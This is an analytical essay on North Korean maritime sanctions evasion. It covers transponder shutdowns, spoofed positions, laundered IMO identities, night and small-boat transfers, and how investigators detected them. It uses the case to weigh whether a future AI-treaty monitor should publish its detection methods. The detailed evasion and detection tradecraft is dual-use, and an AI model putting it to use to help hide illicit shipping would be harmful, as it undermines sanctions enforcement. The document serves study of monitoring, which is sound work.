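# How published open-source exposure changed North Korean sanctions evasion tactics, and whether AI treaty monitors should publish their detection methods

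## The sanctions, the ship tracking and what was published

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the United Nations Security Council responded with sanctions. By the end of 2017 the Council had adopted ten sanctions resolutions, and the later ones targeted the country's trade, especially its coal exports and oil imports. Most of that trade moves by sea, and North Korea and its foreign partners continued it by smuggling. UN investigators, governments and independent researchers tracked the ships and published their findings, often explaining their methods. The smugglers changed their tactics during the same years.

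How far published exposure caused North Korea to change its evasion tactics is disputed. The answer matters for other agreements that states might cheat on, including any that limit AI development. An AI agreement would need a monitor to check that governments comply, and none exists yet. The monitor's designers would have to decide how much to publish about its detection methods, since cheats could read it too. The North Korean case offers years of detailed public reporting on an adversary who could read all of it.

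### What the Security Council banned in 2017

Three resolutions from 2017 shaped the smuggling. In August the UN Security Council banned North Korea's coal exports (Resolution 2371). In September it banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels (Resolution 2375). In these transfers, two vessels move cargo between them at sea so that neither has to bring it through a port. In December the Council capped North Korea's refined petroleum imports at 500,000 barrels a year (Resolution 2397).

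The ban on transfers is the easiest of the three to check from a photograph, because the cargo hardly matters. UN investigators asked the Taiwanese manager of the tanker Shang Yuan Bao why the tanker had been connected to a North Korean ship. The company replied that it had been supplying drinking water through the tanker's petroleum hoses. The operator of another tanker, the Xing Ming Yang 888, gave the same excuse, and the investigators reminded that company that the resolution prohibits all transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels (UN Panel of Experts, 2019).

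A breach of the petroleum cap is harder to prove because it depends on volume, which a photograph of a ship's deck doesn't show. In September 2018 the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that tankers had made at least 148 illicit deliveries to North Korean ports by 18 August. An average of about 3,400 barrels per delivery would have used up the whole year's allowance, and one transfer that the investigators documented that autumn came to more than 57,000 barrels. But the American estimate rested on assumptions about how full the tankers were, and its tables included a column for ships only a third full. Russia replied that "fragmentary information" and computer modelling were not enough to stop legal sales. The investigators had plenty of evidence of transfers but conceded that they lacked definitive evidence of a breach.

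The committee is called the 1718 Committee, after the first sanctions resolution, and consists of the Security Council's members. It can designate a ship, firm or person, which means adding them to a formal sanctions list. A designated ship can be barred from ports worldwide and lose its flag registration, and owners can lose access to their assets. Owners therefore have good reason to hide a listed ship's name and number. On 30 March 2018 the committee designated 27 vessels and 21 companies and other entities at once, mostly over petroleum transfers.

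### How a ship identifies itself

Ship tracking relies mainly on two numbers and a radio transponder. *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the American non-profit C4ADS, explained all three for regulators who might need to detect a disguised ship.

A contractor issues seven-digit IMO numbers to ships on behalf of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. A ship keeps the same number for life, even if it is sold, renamed or rebuilt. International rules require owners to mark the number permanently on the hull or superstructure.

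A ship's MMSI (Maritime Mobile Service Identity) is a nine-digit number assigned to its radio equipment. The flag state issues it, so a ship that changes flag gets a new one. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, an article in The Conversation by Justin Hastings and two other academics, compares it to a phone number. Like a phone number, it can also be reissued to someone else, and the Panel of Experts warned that this can make one ship appear to be in two places without any fraud.

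The transponder, called the Automatic Identification System (AIS), broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed to nearby vessels and to receivers on shore and on satellites. The rules require ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages to carry one. Engineers designed the system to prevent collisions, and it does not verify the identity that the crew enters. The only identifier in every position message is the MMSI number, which is the less permanent of the ship's two numbers. Tracking websites use it to join a ship's reported positions into a track.

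A crew can evade tracking by switching off the ship's transponder, known in the trade as going dark, or by spoofing, which means broadcasting another ship's identity or a false position. Some transponders require a passcode to change the MMSI number, but Boling and colleagues found such passcodes on seafarers' web forums, and anyone can buy a second transponder. Identity laundering takes more work. The operators deceive the issuing body into granting a new IMO number to a ship that does not exist, then sail a real ship under that number or under an identity that the trick has freed up.

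### Matching a radio track to a hull

Boling and colleagues divided a ship's identity into a registered part (the record attached to its IMO number), a digital part (what its transponder broadcasts) and a physical part (its appearance and size). To identify a disguised ship, analysts compare the three parts and look for a mismatch.

1. The analyst starts with the registry entry, which may give the ship's type, year of build, length, breadth, owners and earlier names. Enthusiasts post photographs of ships on public websites, and these fill in the deck layout.
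2. Next comes the AIS history of the identity, which the analyst reads for oddities: long silences, a jump between distant positions, one number broadcasting from two places, a tanker crossing dry land.
3. The analyst picks a position and time from the track and looks for a satellite image of that spot at about that time. If the sea is empty, the position was false. In April 2023 the tanker New Konk went silent and then reappeared on AIS off southern China; Hastings and his co-authors had satellite images showing that it had never moved.
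4. If there is a ship in the image, the analyst measures it and checks the result against the registry.
5. Length narrows the field without settling it, so the analyst compares the pipework, the hatches and the shape of the superstructure with older pictures. Colour counts for least, because a shipyard can repaint a deck in weeks.
6. The analyst then repeats the comparison with earlier and later images, to see where the ship came from and whether the match holds.

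A difference of a few metres in length can matter at the fourth step. The Kingsway, a tanker that the Council had sanctioned, is 107.2 metres long. In 2018 its operators gave it a false registration for a ship about five metres shorter, while a smaller tanker in the same network, the Twins Bull, got one for a ship about six metres longer than itself. That autumn the two ships swapped false identities in a Taiwanese port, and for two days both broadcast the same IMO number, which two legitimate ships would not do. Boling and colleagues suggested that the operators had noticed the mismatch in length and were correcting it, which would mean they were worried about the same measurement that an analyst would make.

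The procedure can fail because registry entries often lack dimensions and some ships have no recent photographs. It can also fail to distinguish identical sister ships, which the operators of the tanker Yuk Tung exploited in 2018 by passing it off as its sister ship.

When a ship stops broadcasting its position, analysts have to trace it through the ship it trades with. *Anatomy of a North Korean Coal Smuggling Operation* (The Diplomat, 2020), by investigators from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes one such case. A satellite photographed the cargo ship Ever Glory loading coal at the North Korean port of Taean on 24 August 2019. It then sailed for China broadcasting as a Nigerian vessel that did not exist, alongside the Jin Hung 9, which broadcast nothing. A third ship, the Chinese-flagged Yun Zhou 9, left a usable track. AIS data and an image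 placed it at the Chinese port of Lanshan on 4 September, apparently unloading, and it then headed for waters about 40 kilometres off the port of Lianyungang. An image from the next day showed it there, riding high in the water with its holds open. The Jin Hung 9 was on one side of it, with a floating cargo platform between them, and the Ever Glory was manoeuvring towards the other side. The Yun Zhou 9 left about a day later and arrived at a terminal in Caofeidian on 9 September to unload.

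The case rests on the order of events. The ship was empty, spent a day beside two vessels from North Korea, and then had a cargo. The investigators used the AIS data to work out where to look and the images to see which other vessels were there. They could not tell from either who had bought the coal. They also could not identify the Yun Zhou 9's owner, and they found no evidence that the terminal's operator knew where the cargo came from.

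### Who published, and how the UN's investigators lost their mandate

The UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009, carried out the official investigations. Its members, eight at most, collected evidence from governments, wrote to shipowners and flag registries, inspected seized vessels and recommended names for designation. They issued 20 detailed public reports between 2010 and 2024. The March 2019 report runs to 379 pages with its annexes, which reproduce shipowners' replies and false registration papers. It covers a year in which the Panel was investigating more than 50 vessels and 160 companies.

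Some governments also published their own evidence. Japan was the most visible on maritime evasion, releasing sightings by its ships and aircraft within days. For example, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by NAM SAN 8* (2018) gave the North Korean tanker's IMO number, the location, and the name of the Japanese naval vessel that spotted it.

Outside government, RUSI ran Project Sandstone, a series of investigations into North Korean shipping that used commercial satellite images, AIS data and company records that anyone can obtain or buy. RUSI's *On the Trail of the Tae Yang* followed a single ship through a series of false identities. *The Phantom Fleet*, by Byrne, Byrne and Somerville, described a large and apparently coordinated fleet carrying coal into Chinese waters. C4ADS investigated the same networks, sometimes together with RUSI.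 Kuo and Sung's *Black Gold*, a joint publication of the two organisations, exposed oil-smuggling networks. In a 2021 C4ADS study of identity laundering, Boling and colleagues counted at least 11 ships involved and explained how to detect the practice so that law enforcement and regulators could do it themselves.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the Security Council resolution that would have renewed the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN no longer had anyone appointed to report on them. That October eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. In its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the team accused Russia of ending the Panel to avoid scrutiny of Russian arms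 purchases from North Korea, which the Panel had begun to investigate. The team's members are opponents of Russia, but the Panel's investigation is a matter of record.

Some Security Council members seem to feel that the new team lacks the authority of a body mandated by the Council, as the Panel was, according to *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The team had published two reports by May 2026. It draws partly on the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit whose chief executive, James Byrne, earlier directed RUSI's open-source team, so some of the same expertise has remained in use after both the Panel and the original project ended.

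### What a published case gives away

The case of one tanker shows how much or how little a publisher can disclose. On the night of 24 February 2018, a Japanese P-3C patrol plane found the Xin Yuan 18 alongside a North Korean tanker, the Chon Ma San, about 250 kilometres off Shanghai. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2018) announced the sighting and notified the 1718 Committee. The announcement described the Xin Yuan 18 as Maldivian-flagged, but MarineLink reported that the Maldives promptly denied having any such vessel on its register.

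The ship, later renamed the Subblic, has not broadcast under its own identity since that month. Boling and colleagues found it again through a different tanker, the Smooth Sea 28, which stopped transmitting in a Chinese bay in January 2019. Three minutes later and about 300 metres away, a supposedly brand-new tanker, the Smooth Sea 22, transmitted for the first time. The Smooth Sea 28 had apparently taken a laundered identity and left its own vacant. In March a company called Milyan R acquired the vacant identity, by then renamed Hai Zhou 168. The only other ship that Milyan R owned and managed was the Subblic. The Hai Zhou 168 began broadcasting again the same month, and satellite images from May showed that the ship sending the signal was the Subblic, with its deck repainted orange. A year later a different ship, the Xing Ming Yang 888, was using that identity off Taiwan, so the match between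 ship and identity had to be made afresh each time.

This story mixes four kinds of information. The finding is the conclusion that a named party broke a rule, here that the Subblic carried fuel to North Korea, reportedly at least 17 times in 2019 and 2020. The indicators are the signs that something was wrong, such as the long AIS silence, the three-minute handover, or two tankers side by side at night. The detection method is the procedure used to draw a conclusion from those signs, here by comparing AIS positions, satellite images and ownership records. The sources are the suppliers of the data, here the Japanese aircraft, the satellite companies Planet Labs, Airbus and Maxar, and the tracking firm Windward.

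Publishers have released different combinations of source, indicators, method and finding. Japan named its source, including the air wing and its base, and described the indicators. It said only that its method was "a comprehensive assessment", and it wrote that it "strongly suspects" a transfer rather than making a finding. Boling and colleagues published all four. The Panel usually gave findings with ship names and IMO numbers and often explained its reasoning, but it credited many of its images only to "Member State". The Monitoring Team uses a similar credit, "an MSMT participating state".

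Each item is also useful to a smuggler. A finding reveals that a particular ship is no longer safe to use, and an indicator reveals which behaviour attracts attention. A method reveals what he would have to falsify next time, and a source reveals who or what can see him.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a monitor of tankers or AI developers should publish. Some want it to keep its detection methods confidential, because violators who learn how they were caught will change what they do. Others want it to publish the methods, because governments, courts and companies will not act on accusations they cannot check, and outsiders cannot help find violations if they do not know how. A third group wants it to publish its findings with enough evidence to persuade, but withhold the details of methods and sources that violators could use.

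## From disabled transponders to false ship identities

North Korean ships were switching off their transponders at least four years before the trade bans of 2017. By 2018 some of the ships working for North Korea were using a tactic that was harder to notice, transmitting the identities of other ships. UN investigators described both tactics publicly, so the dates of their reports can be compared with the dates when each new tactic appeared at sea.

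### Going dark

In the summer of 2013 Panama detained the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean freighter that had come from Cuba with about 240 tons of arms and related equipment hidden under sugar. Investigators gained access to the ship, and the UN Panel of Experts (2014) said this gave "an unrivalled insight" into ways around sanctions. Export Law Blog's *UN Panel Sticks Fork in Norks, Says They’re Done* summarised the evasive steps listed in the Panel's report, which came out on 6 March 2014. After unloading in Havana, the ship drifted for ten days north of Cuba and then went to the port of Mariel to pick up the weapons. To hide the stop at Mariel, the crew switched off the ship's AIS transponder and left the port off the list of earlier ports they gave the Panama Canal Authority.

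The practice of switching off transponders was public knowledge by March 2014 at the latest, and North Korean crews kept doing it. In late June of that year another freighter, the Mu Du Bong, passed through the Panama Canal, called at Cuba and disappeared from commercial tracking for more than a week. It ran aground off Mexico on 14 July. King's College London's *UN panel to investigate North Korean cargo ship at Mexican port* noted that this closely resembled the Chong Chon Gang's voyage. The tracking gap was only an indicator and did not establish what the Mu Du Bong had been carrying.

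Four years later the practice was routine. The cargo ship Wise Honest was loading coal at the North Korean port of Nampo on 11 March 2018. Indonesia detained it around 1 April with 25,500 tons on board, worth $2.99 million according to the contract. Indonesian officials told the UN investigators that the ship had entered their waters with its AIS off and had not reported to the port. They also found two sets of registration papers on board, one from Sierra Leone and one from North Korea, and prosecuted the captain for "knowingly hoisting a false flag". A ship with two flags counts as stateless under the law of the sea, which exposes it to boarding by foreign navies. Turning off AIS had hidden the voyage, but a UN member state had an image of the ship loading at Nampo and passed it on.

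The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) described sailing with AIS off as common to all North Korean-flagged vessels in prohibited trade. Other ships had reasons to switch it off too. An oil supplier told the Panel that brokers on the Chinese messaging service WeChat had asked him at least twice in 2017 to switch off his ship's AIS. The brokers worked for tankers that refuelled fishing fleets that wanted to avoid being caught fishing illegally in protected Chinese waters. Ships that meet with AIS off also need another way to recognise each other. The Panel found that in at least one case, the receiving ship sent a photograph over WeChat of the last four digits of a Chinese banknote, which the supply ship used to check that it had the right customer.

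### A contract clause against silence

In 2018 the Panel proposed an "AIS switch-off clause" to discourage ships from disabling their transponders. The clause, written into a shipping or supply contract, requires the ship to keep transmitting throughout and puts the contract at risk if it stops. The Panel promoted it in meetings with industry and governments between February and June. It also wrote to the flag registries and insurers that had served ships caught in illegal transfers, and to the region's main commodity traders and oil refiners, asking what checks they made.

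No flag registry that replied monitored the AIS signals of its own ships, and no insurer that replied said it did so for the vessels whose cargo it covered. Traders had done more. Three of the largest global commodity trading companies had adopted some form of the clause, along with a smaller number of Asian oil traders and refiners. Most of these companies ran their regional business from Singapore, and their place in the supply chain was useful because they sold the fuel that tankers later transferred at sea. The Panel still described the companies that had adopted the clause as a minority of the trade.

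Some companies had also accepted terms that covered the cargo rather than the AIS signal. One major trader required full proof that the fuel had reached its stated buyer, and two others restricted where the cargo could go. A crew can meet the switch-off clause by sending a false signal, but it would still lack proof of delivery, though forged papers might supply that. The Panel hoped that wider use of its measures would leave fewer charter ships willing to switch off "or otherwise manipulate" their AIS. A case of manipulation that the traders' checks failed to catch was already under way.

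### The Yuk Tung becomes the Maika

The 1718 Committee designated the tanker Yuk Tung on 30 March 2018 because of a transfer to a North Korean tanker that January. It also designated the ship's owner. By 22 May the Yuk Tung was in the East China Sea, transmitting as the Maika, supposedly a Panamanian ship, with the IMO number 9033969.

The number belonged to a real tanker called the Hika, registered in the Comoros. While the Yuk Tung was using its number, the Hika was anchored off Lomé in West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away. The same builder had built both tankers in the same year to the same design, so they matched in profile, tonnage and equipment.

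The operators then changed the details that differed, removing the letters "YT" from the funnel and painting the new name and the false IMO number on the hull. They also obtained an Equatorial Guinea certificate of registry that was either forged or issued on false pretences. The registry did not answer when the Panel asked which. The papers listed a Seychelles company as owner, and a ship manager in Taiwan said it had set up that company for a "Mr. Lai", with whom it had lost touch. The disguise was inconsistent, because the ship's signal gave its flag as Panama, its certificate gave Equatorial Guinea, and the ship to which the IMO number belonged flew the flag of the Comoros.

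The Hika left West Africa on its last voyage on 24 July and reached the scrapping beach at Chittagong, Bangladesh, on 9 October. On the way, its AIS name changed to Mahika, one letter away from the impostor's name, Maika. The false broadcasts had begun two months before that voyage. The two tankers had followed similar trading patterns in East Africa and Asia before the designation, and the Panel was investigating whether their owners had colluded.

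On 28 October, nearly three weeks after the Hika went to the scrapyard, the Yuk Tung met the tanker Ocean Explorer and took on 57,623 barrels of petroleum products worth $5.73 million. The transfer was more than a tenth of what North Korea could legally import in a year. A member state reported it to the Panel on 11 November, with a photograph. The investigators then used tracking platforms, ship radar, maritime databases and the scrapping records to establish that the false broadcasts had gone on from May into November.

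Earlier reports by the UN Panel of Experts had documented a disabled AIS signal as a sign of illegal transfers, but the Yuk Tung had a working signal that transmitted a false number. The Panel wrote that this number "triggered no alerts" among flag states, commercial tracking platforms or other maritime service providers. Neither the insurers nor the American and Singaporean banks that handled the payments noticed anything. The Panel called the case the most sophisticated North Korean identity fraud it had seen.

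The fraud was more elaborate than switching off a transponder, but not especially hard to detect. Boling and colleagues classed this kind of disguise as "tampering", since it leaves the official register untouched, and argued that cross-checking ship databases should expose it. The Yuk Tung's operators still got away with it for five months, and the Panel's survey suggests why. The registries and insurers that answered were not looking at AIS at all, and the traders who had begun to look were checking only that ships were transmitting.

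The buyer's identity was also unclear. Hin Leong, the largest oil trader in the region, had agreed to supply a Singapore company, Yuantai Fuel Trading. People claiming to represent a Belize-registered firm had approached Yuantai, and that firm later produced papers naming a building-materials company in the United Arab Emirates as its client. The Panel could not verify the papers. Hin Leong and Yuantai both opened their records, and the Panel accepted that Hin Leong had not known where the fuel was going. It also noted that Hin Leong had not introduced a clause requiring proof of delivery. The Panel had recommended the clause in a letter to the company on 10 May, less than two weeks before the first known false broadcast. In December Hin Leong told the Panel that it had stopped ship-to-ship transfers and withdrawn its vessels from the East China Sea.

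The Panel expected more such cases, partly because of the standard contract in East Asian waters. Under its "free on board" terms, the seller's liability for the cargo ends when the fuel passes the guardrail of the receiving ship, so the seller has little reason to ask what happens next. The Panel argued that these terms do not protect the seller if the transfer breaks sanctions, and recommended that traders examine the AIS history of every ship they supply. A trader who checked the supposed Maika's history might have found the same number off Lomé, which a test for missing signals could not have shown.

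### New numbers

Ships had been altering their identities before the Yuk Tung did. The Maritime Executive's *North Korean ships continue to flout sanctions*, from 2017, reported the Panel's finding that eight blacklisted ships had taken new names, flags, call signs and MMSI numbers and had left their IMO numbers out of their AIS broadcasts and documents. Most belonged to the company that had operated the Chong Chon Gang. Several blacklisted ships made no effort to hide and still called at Russian and Japanese ports. Because a missing IMO number can be noticed, the Yuk Tung's operators instead used a complete set of identifiers from a real ship.

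Identity laundering goes further, because it produces an IMO number that belongs to no other ship. The earliest reported case connected to North Korea, according to Boling and colleagues, was the cargo ship Xin Sheng Hai, which had allegedly carried North Korean coal in August and September 2017. On 14 December it stopped broadcasting its identity, and six hours later it began to transmit as the Talent Ace, with a newly issued IMO number. Someone had tailored the new registration to the real ship, with the same gross tonnage and a build year one year earlier. Under the new identity, the ship obtained a flag from Togo and a safety classification, and possibly insurance from a German firm. A month later, on 13 January 2018, South Korean authorities detained it at Gunsan and found documents on board showing how the network had presented it as a first-time applicant.

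In the March 2019 report that exposed the Yuk Tung, the Panel also wrote that owners had deceived the International Maritime Organization into issuing new identification numbers. The tactics are listed below in order of use.

| Tactic | Early dated case | Panel's published account |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off AIS | Chong Chon Gang, summer 2013 | March 2014 |
| New MMSI numbers, omitted IMO numbers | Eight blacklisted ships, by early 2017 | Early 2017 |
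| Fraudulently obtained IMO number | Xin Sheng Hai, 14 December 2017 | March 2019 |
| Complete identity of a sister ship | Yuk Tung, 22 May 2018 | March 2019 |

The Panel described going dark about three years before the first of these disguises appeared. That description could have prompted them, but so could the designations and port bans that came in the same interval. The two most elaborate tactics were both in use well before the Panel described either of them, and laundering, the harder of the two, appeared first. The smugglers therefore did not simply adopt a more difficult tactic each time a report came out.

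The Kingsway shows how long a laundered identity could last. The tanker had transferred fuel to a North Korean ship before being listed in December 2017. Taiwan refused it entry to the port of Kaohsiung the following January, and a few days later it stopped transmitting in the South China Sea. Satellite images show it at anchor off Singapore from at least February to May, while the crew repainted its grey deck green. In July it reappeared on AIS with a new IMO number. Boling and colleagues could not establish what its operators had told the registry, but suggested that the operators had passed it off as a Chinese coastal ship, which would not previously have needed an international number.

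The Kingsway then returned to what looked like fuel smuggling and still stopped broadcasting its position near known smuggling meeting points. In January 2021 it anchored for a month at Kaohsiung, which had turned it away three years earlier. South Korea detained it that May when it came into Busan to change crews. Its partner, the Twins Bull, used its false identity for less time. In May 2020 the official record for that identity changed to "never existed", and two months later the ship went back to its real identification number under a new Indonesian owner.

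Laundering a ship's identity takes more work than borrowing an MMSI number. The operators need paperwork that will satisfy the registry, often a shipyard, and enough coordination that two ships do not broadcast one identity at once. The tanker whose vacated identity later went to the Subblic arrived at a Bangkok dock in December 2016 and spent about 20 months there while workers rebuilt its deck. Boling and colleagues thought it highly likely that the purpose was disguise. If that was the aim from the start, the scheme is older than the 2017 trade bans and the Japanese photographs that exposed the Subblic in February 2018. But the owners may equally have begun an ordinary refit and decided later to use it as a disguise.

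The expense also helps explain why Boling and colleagues found only 11 ships. Most smuggling ships didn't need a false identity, because a ship that isn't on a sanctions list can pass a basic compliance check under its own name. According to Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping*, only 14 of the 57 vessels named in one Panel report were under formal sanctions.

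North Korean ships also kept using cruder methods. The first three digits of an MMSI number indicate the ship's flag, so a crew can falsely claim a flag by changing them. Hulina, in *Nothing if not persistent*, a post on the Arms Control Wonk blog, traced three voyages in 2019 and 2020 by ships using false Fijian or Cambodian numbers. One cargo ship off China broadcast as the A Li of Fiji, a country that operates no international cargo ships. Its IMO number belonged to an Indian tugboat and differed by a single digit from that of the North Korean ship Yon Pung 3, which was the same length as the A Li. When Hulina put the two ships' positions on one map, they formed a single track. A North Korean tanker, the Song Won, used its own number near home and a Fijian or Cambodian one near the Chinese coast. Anyone with a ship database could have detected these disguises within minutes, and the ships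 used them after the Panel had already published far better ones.

### False voyages

A ship can also keep transmitting but report a false position. The tanker New Konk did this and used nearly every other tactic described so far, according to The Conversation's history of the ship. It was built in Japan in 1991 and had spent years on ordinary commercial work for South Korean firms. On 19 June 2019 it was photographed passing oil to another tanker at sea, and UN investigators began to follow it. In October, seven months after the Panel published the Yuk Tung case and four months after the photograph, it stopped using its own IMO and MMSI numbers. It is unclear from the dates alone how much each event influenced the change.

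The New Konk next took the identity of the Mouson 328, a similar-looking tanker that had moved to a new MMSI number and left its old one free. The Panel detected this with a satellite image from August 2020, in which the ship broadcasting as the Mouson 328 had the New Konk's dimensions and shape. Late that year the New Konk entered the Fujian Yihe shipyard in eastern China with a red deck, and it left with a green one, a new name and another MMSI number. The Mouson 328 had been at the same yard in October 2019, and the rebuilt tanker from Bangkok had been there a year before that, when the yard supposedly launched it as a new ship.

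In the spring of 2023 the New Konk transmitted a false track. It showed the ship leaving the Chinese coast in early April, sailing east and then south into the Taiwan Strait, jumping to the South China Sea, returning to the East China Sea, and then loitering in the Yellow Sea for about a week. The ship was actually in Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast, when this track began. It later sailed north through the Yellow Sea to the North Korean coast, where on the night of 3 July it transferred oil to a tanker that took the oil to Nampo. The false track ended the same day, and the signal resumed soon afterwards in the middle of the Yellow Sea. The crew had combined the two methods, transmitting false positions during the months of travel and stopping transmission for the delivery.

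Ships elsewhere also kept turning off their transponders. The UN Panel of Experts wrote in 2021 that misuse of AIS was continuing even as the ships and the companies behind them became more sophisticated. In a summary of the Panel's findings for 2023, the tracking firm Windward noted that tankers often waited in Sansha Bay without transmitting. Nine years after the Panel had publicly described the practice, it still worked well enough there that crews did not need a better method.

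The New Konk broke down in the second half of 2023, and Hastings and his co-authors do not know whether it sailed again. Its IMO number appeared once more, in the South China Sea in June 2025, together with a fraudulent MMSI number. They think another ship was using the IMO number.

It is hard to count how many sanctioned ships falsify their positions, and the best attempt so far is not specific to North Korea. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) studied AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It mainly looked for outside GPS interference, of the kind armies use, which shifts the reported positions of many ships at once. Finding this interference required separating out, in stages, the ships that were falsifying their own signals.

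1. A statistical model predicts each ship's next position from its recent speed and course.
2. The program marks a reported position as implausible if it is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or lies on land.
3. Under the strict test, a ship counts only if at least 70 per cent of its positions over 30 minutes are implausible. Under the loose test, one such position is enough.
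4. The program then looks for other ships with similar errors at the same place and time. If there are many, the likely cause is outside interference. A ship that is alone in its errors is either falsifying its signal or has a faulty or duplicated transponder.

The researchers compared the remaining ships' identifiers with the American, EU and British sanctions lists. Under the strict test, 16 sanctioned ships were probably falsifying their positions, and under the loose one, 215 were. Most were oil tankers, and several worked the export routes from Russian ports. The range is wide because one odd position can easily be an error, and because another ship may be using a sanctioned ship's number, as probably happened with the New Konk's. Both figures also omit ships that stay below the threshold by reporting positions a few kilometres off their true course, as the researchers acknowledge, and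 ships that send true positions under a laundered identity.

A false position appeals to operators of sanctioned tankers because it leaves no gap in the ship's AIS record. Raymaker and colleagues write that insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships now treat AIS silence as a warning sign. Tankers in sanctioned trade still need insurance and somewhere to dock, and misleading data draws less attention than a long outage. Raymaker and colleagues took this explanation from earlier work on sanctions compliance and did not ask any crews. It also seems to conflict with the Panel's 2018 survey, in which no insurer that replied was monitoring AIS. If both are accurate, silence started causing tankers problems sometime after the survey, well after the Yuk Tung's operators had stopped relying on it.

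Their main example was the Hyperion, a tanker that carried Russian oil. Near Vladivostok its signal repeatedly placed it inland, while other ships on the same route showed no such errors, which suggested that the tanker itself was the cause. It sent false positions only on the approaches to port. Harbour staff and nearby crews could see the ship, so the signal could mislead only people tracking it remotely through satellite receivers and websites. The United States, the EU and Britain sanctioned the Hyperion between January and July 2025, and the data end in early February, so it was falsifying its position before some of them had listed it.

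## Night transfers, small craft, new locations and newly bought ships

False signals and borrowed identities mislead people who track ships electronically, but they do little against the patrol planes and satellites that took many of the pictures in the UN reports. To avoid being photographed or recognized, North Korean crews and their suppliers met at night, used boats too small to trace, moved to different waters and replaced ships that investigators had identified. The UN Panel of Experts recorded all of these tactics, but it also recorded foreign tankers sailing straight into North Korea's main oil port, which does not fit a simple pattern of growing concealment.

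### Meeting at night

The UN Panel of Experts listed night transfers among North Korea's evasion methods in March 2019 but did not say when they began. The practice was already public, because Japan's announcement about the Xin Yuan 18 a year earlier had described two ships meeting at night. A Japanese plane had found them despite the darkness.

The UN Panel of Experts (2020) described a more careful attempt. On 28 May 2019 the tanker Rui Hong 916 met a North Korean tanker, the Kum Un San, at night in the East China Sea. The Rui Hong 916 was not transmitting on AIS, and the 9 in the name on its hull had been painted out. UN member states still documented the meeting, and the Panel traced the Rui Hong 916 to its previous Japanese owner.

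By 2023 the timing had changed a little. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) wrote that illicit transfers usually took place at dawn or dusk and listed shorter transfers among the ways of avoiding detection. It gave no durations, so it is unclear how much shorter they had become.

Darkness also gave suppliers an excuse. In February 2023 a tanker called the Ever Glory (not the coal ship of the same name that RUSI tracked) met the Diamond 8, a tanker broadcasting as the Shunli. The Ever Glory's owner told the Panel that its captain had not recorded the other ship's identity because they berthed at night and he could not see well. The owner also denied that the Ever Glory had ever been alongside a ship named Shunli. But someone had posted a video of the two ships side by side on social media, in a language that matched the nationality of the Ever Glory's crew.

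### Boats without numbers

The March 2019 report also listed small, unregistered vessels as an evasion method, and the evidence dates from the previous summer. On 30 November 2018, a member state gave the UN Panel of Experts images taken between 2 June and 9 August, which showed at least six North Korean tankers making transfers at sea, some on consecutive days.

In three cases the partner was a larger foreign-flagged tanker that the Panel could name. Two of these were the Shang Yuan Bao and the Xing Ming Yang 888, whose managers claimed to have been supplying drinking water. The Panel wrote to the ships' flag states and managers, and Panama struck the Shang Yuan Bao off its register that September. In several other cases the partner was a smaller, unidentified vessel in the East China Sea, so the Panel had no owner or registry to question.

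These boats are hard to trace because many have no IMO number and so don't appear in the international register. They are also small, so a supplier needs several of them to move a cargo. Delivery receipts from 2021 record three such transfers of 500 to 670 tons each, while the foreign tankers typical of the trade could carry between 5,000 and 20,000 tons.

Investigators sometimes learned more by asking the supplier. On 27 October 2019 the Hua Shun 168, a boat with no IMO number, met a North Korean tanker, probably the Myong Ryu 1, one of the six in the 2018 images. An Indian-flagged tanker had supplied the Hua Shun 168 that week. That tanker's owners gave the UN Panel of Experts information showing that some of the people involved had also arranged fuel for the Yun Hong 8, a Chinese-flagged tanker that delivered to North Korea at least ten times in 2019.

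According to the same owners, the Yun Hong 8 got a new name after it collided with their Indian-flagged tanker during a transfer and they refused to allow any more. Under pressure from the charterer's representative on board, the tanker's master provided paint to change the name to "Yun Hong 18" so that he could tell his managers it was a different ship. He had already reported, on 20 October, that an American "monitoring asset" had circled his vessel twice. Warnings about the sanctions followed by radio every few hours. Although the people at sea knew they were being watched, the tanker made another transfer to the Yun Hong 8 on 23 October and two more on 11 November.

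Sellers can also name small boats as buyers to hide where oil went. In May 2021 the tanker Sky Venus transferred oil to vessels whose names were always hidden, according to its owner, Cheng Chiun Shipping. The UN Panel of Experts (2022) then learned from a third party that the company did have names for three of them, all small Chinese coastal vessels. AIS tracks placed all three elsewhere on the dates of the supposed transfers, one of them in inland waters. The company insisted that it had sold only to inland boats and fishing boats. A member state concluded that the company had knowingly helped to send hundreds of thousands of barrels to North Korea. The Panel found only that the company was "either unable or unwilling" to support several of its claims.

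### Where the ships met

In 2018 North Korean ships transferred most of their coal in the Gulf of Tonkin, between Vietnam and southern China. Some of the fleet's largest ships loaded in North Korea every month and made the long voyage south. In 2019 the UN Panel of Experts found that transfers in the gulf had fallen substantially, while deliveries to the Chinese port areas of Ningbo-Zhoushan and Lianyungang had increased. Both are much closer to North Korea, so the voyages take less time and money and probably expose the ships to less scrutiny.

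The new locations were not secluded. An image from 10 October 2019 shows many North Korean ships anchored together near Ningbo-Zhoushan, one of China's main port areas. At Lianyungang, North Korean ships transferred coal using floating cranes, which are easy to spot from above.

Ships in the oil trade sheltered more in other countries' territorial waters, where foreign patrols could not follow them. A member state saw North Korean tankers, listed ships and foreign suppliers do this between July and September 2019, and the Panel called the practice relatively new. From 2020 the Panel reported that foreign tankers carrying fuel for North Korea often waited between deliveries in Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast. The tankers New Konk and Unica were broadcasting from there in May 2022, and satellite images showed both in the bay that June, along with the Diamond 8.

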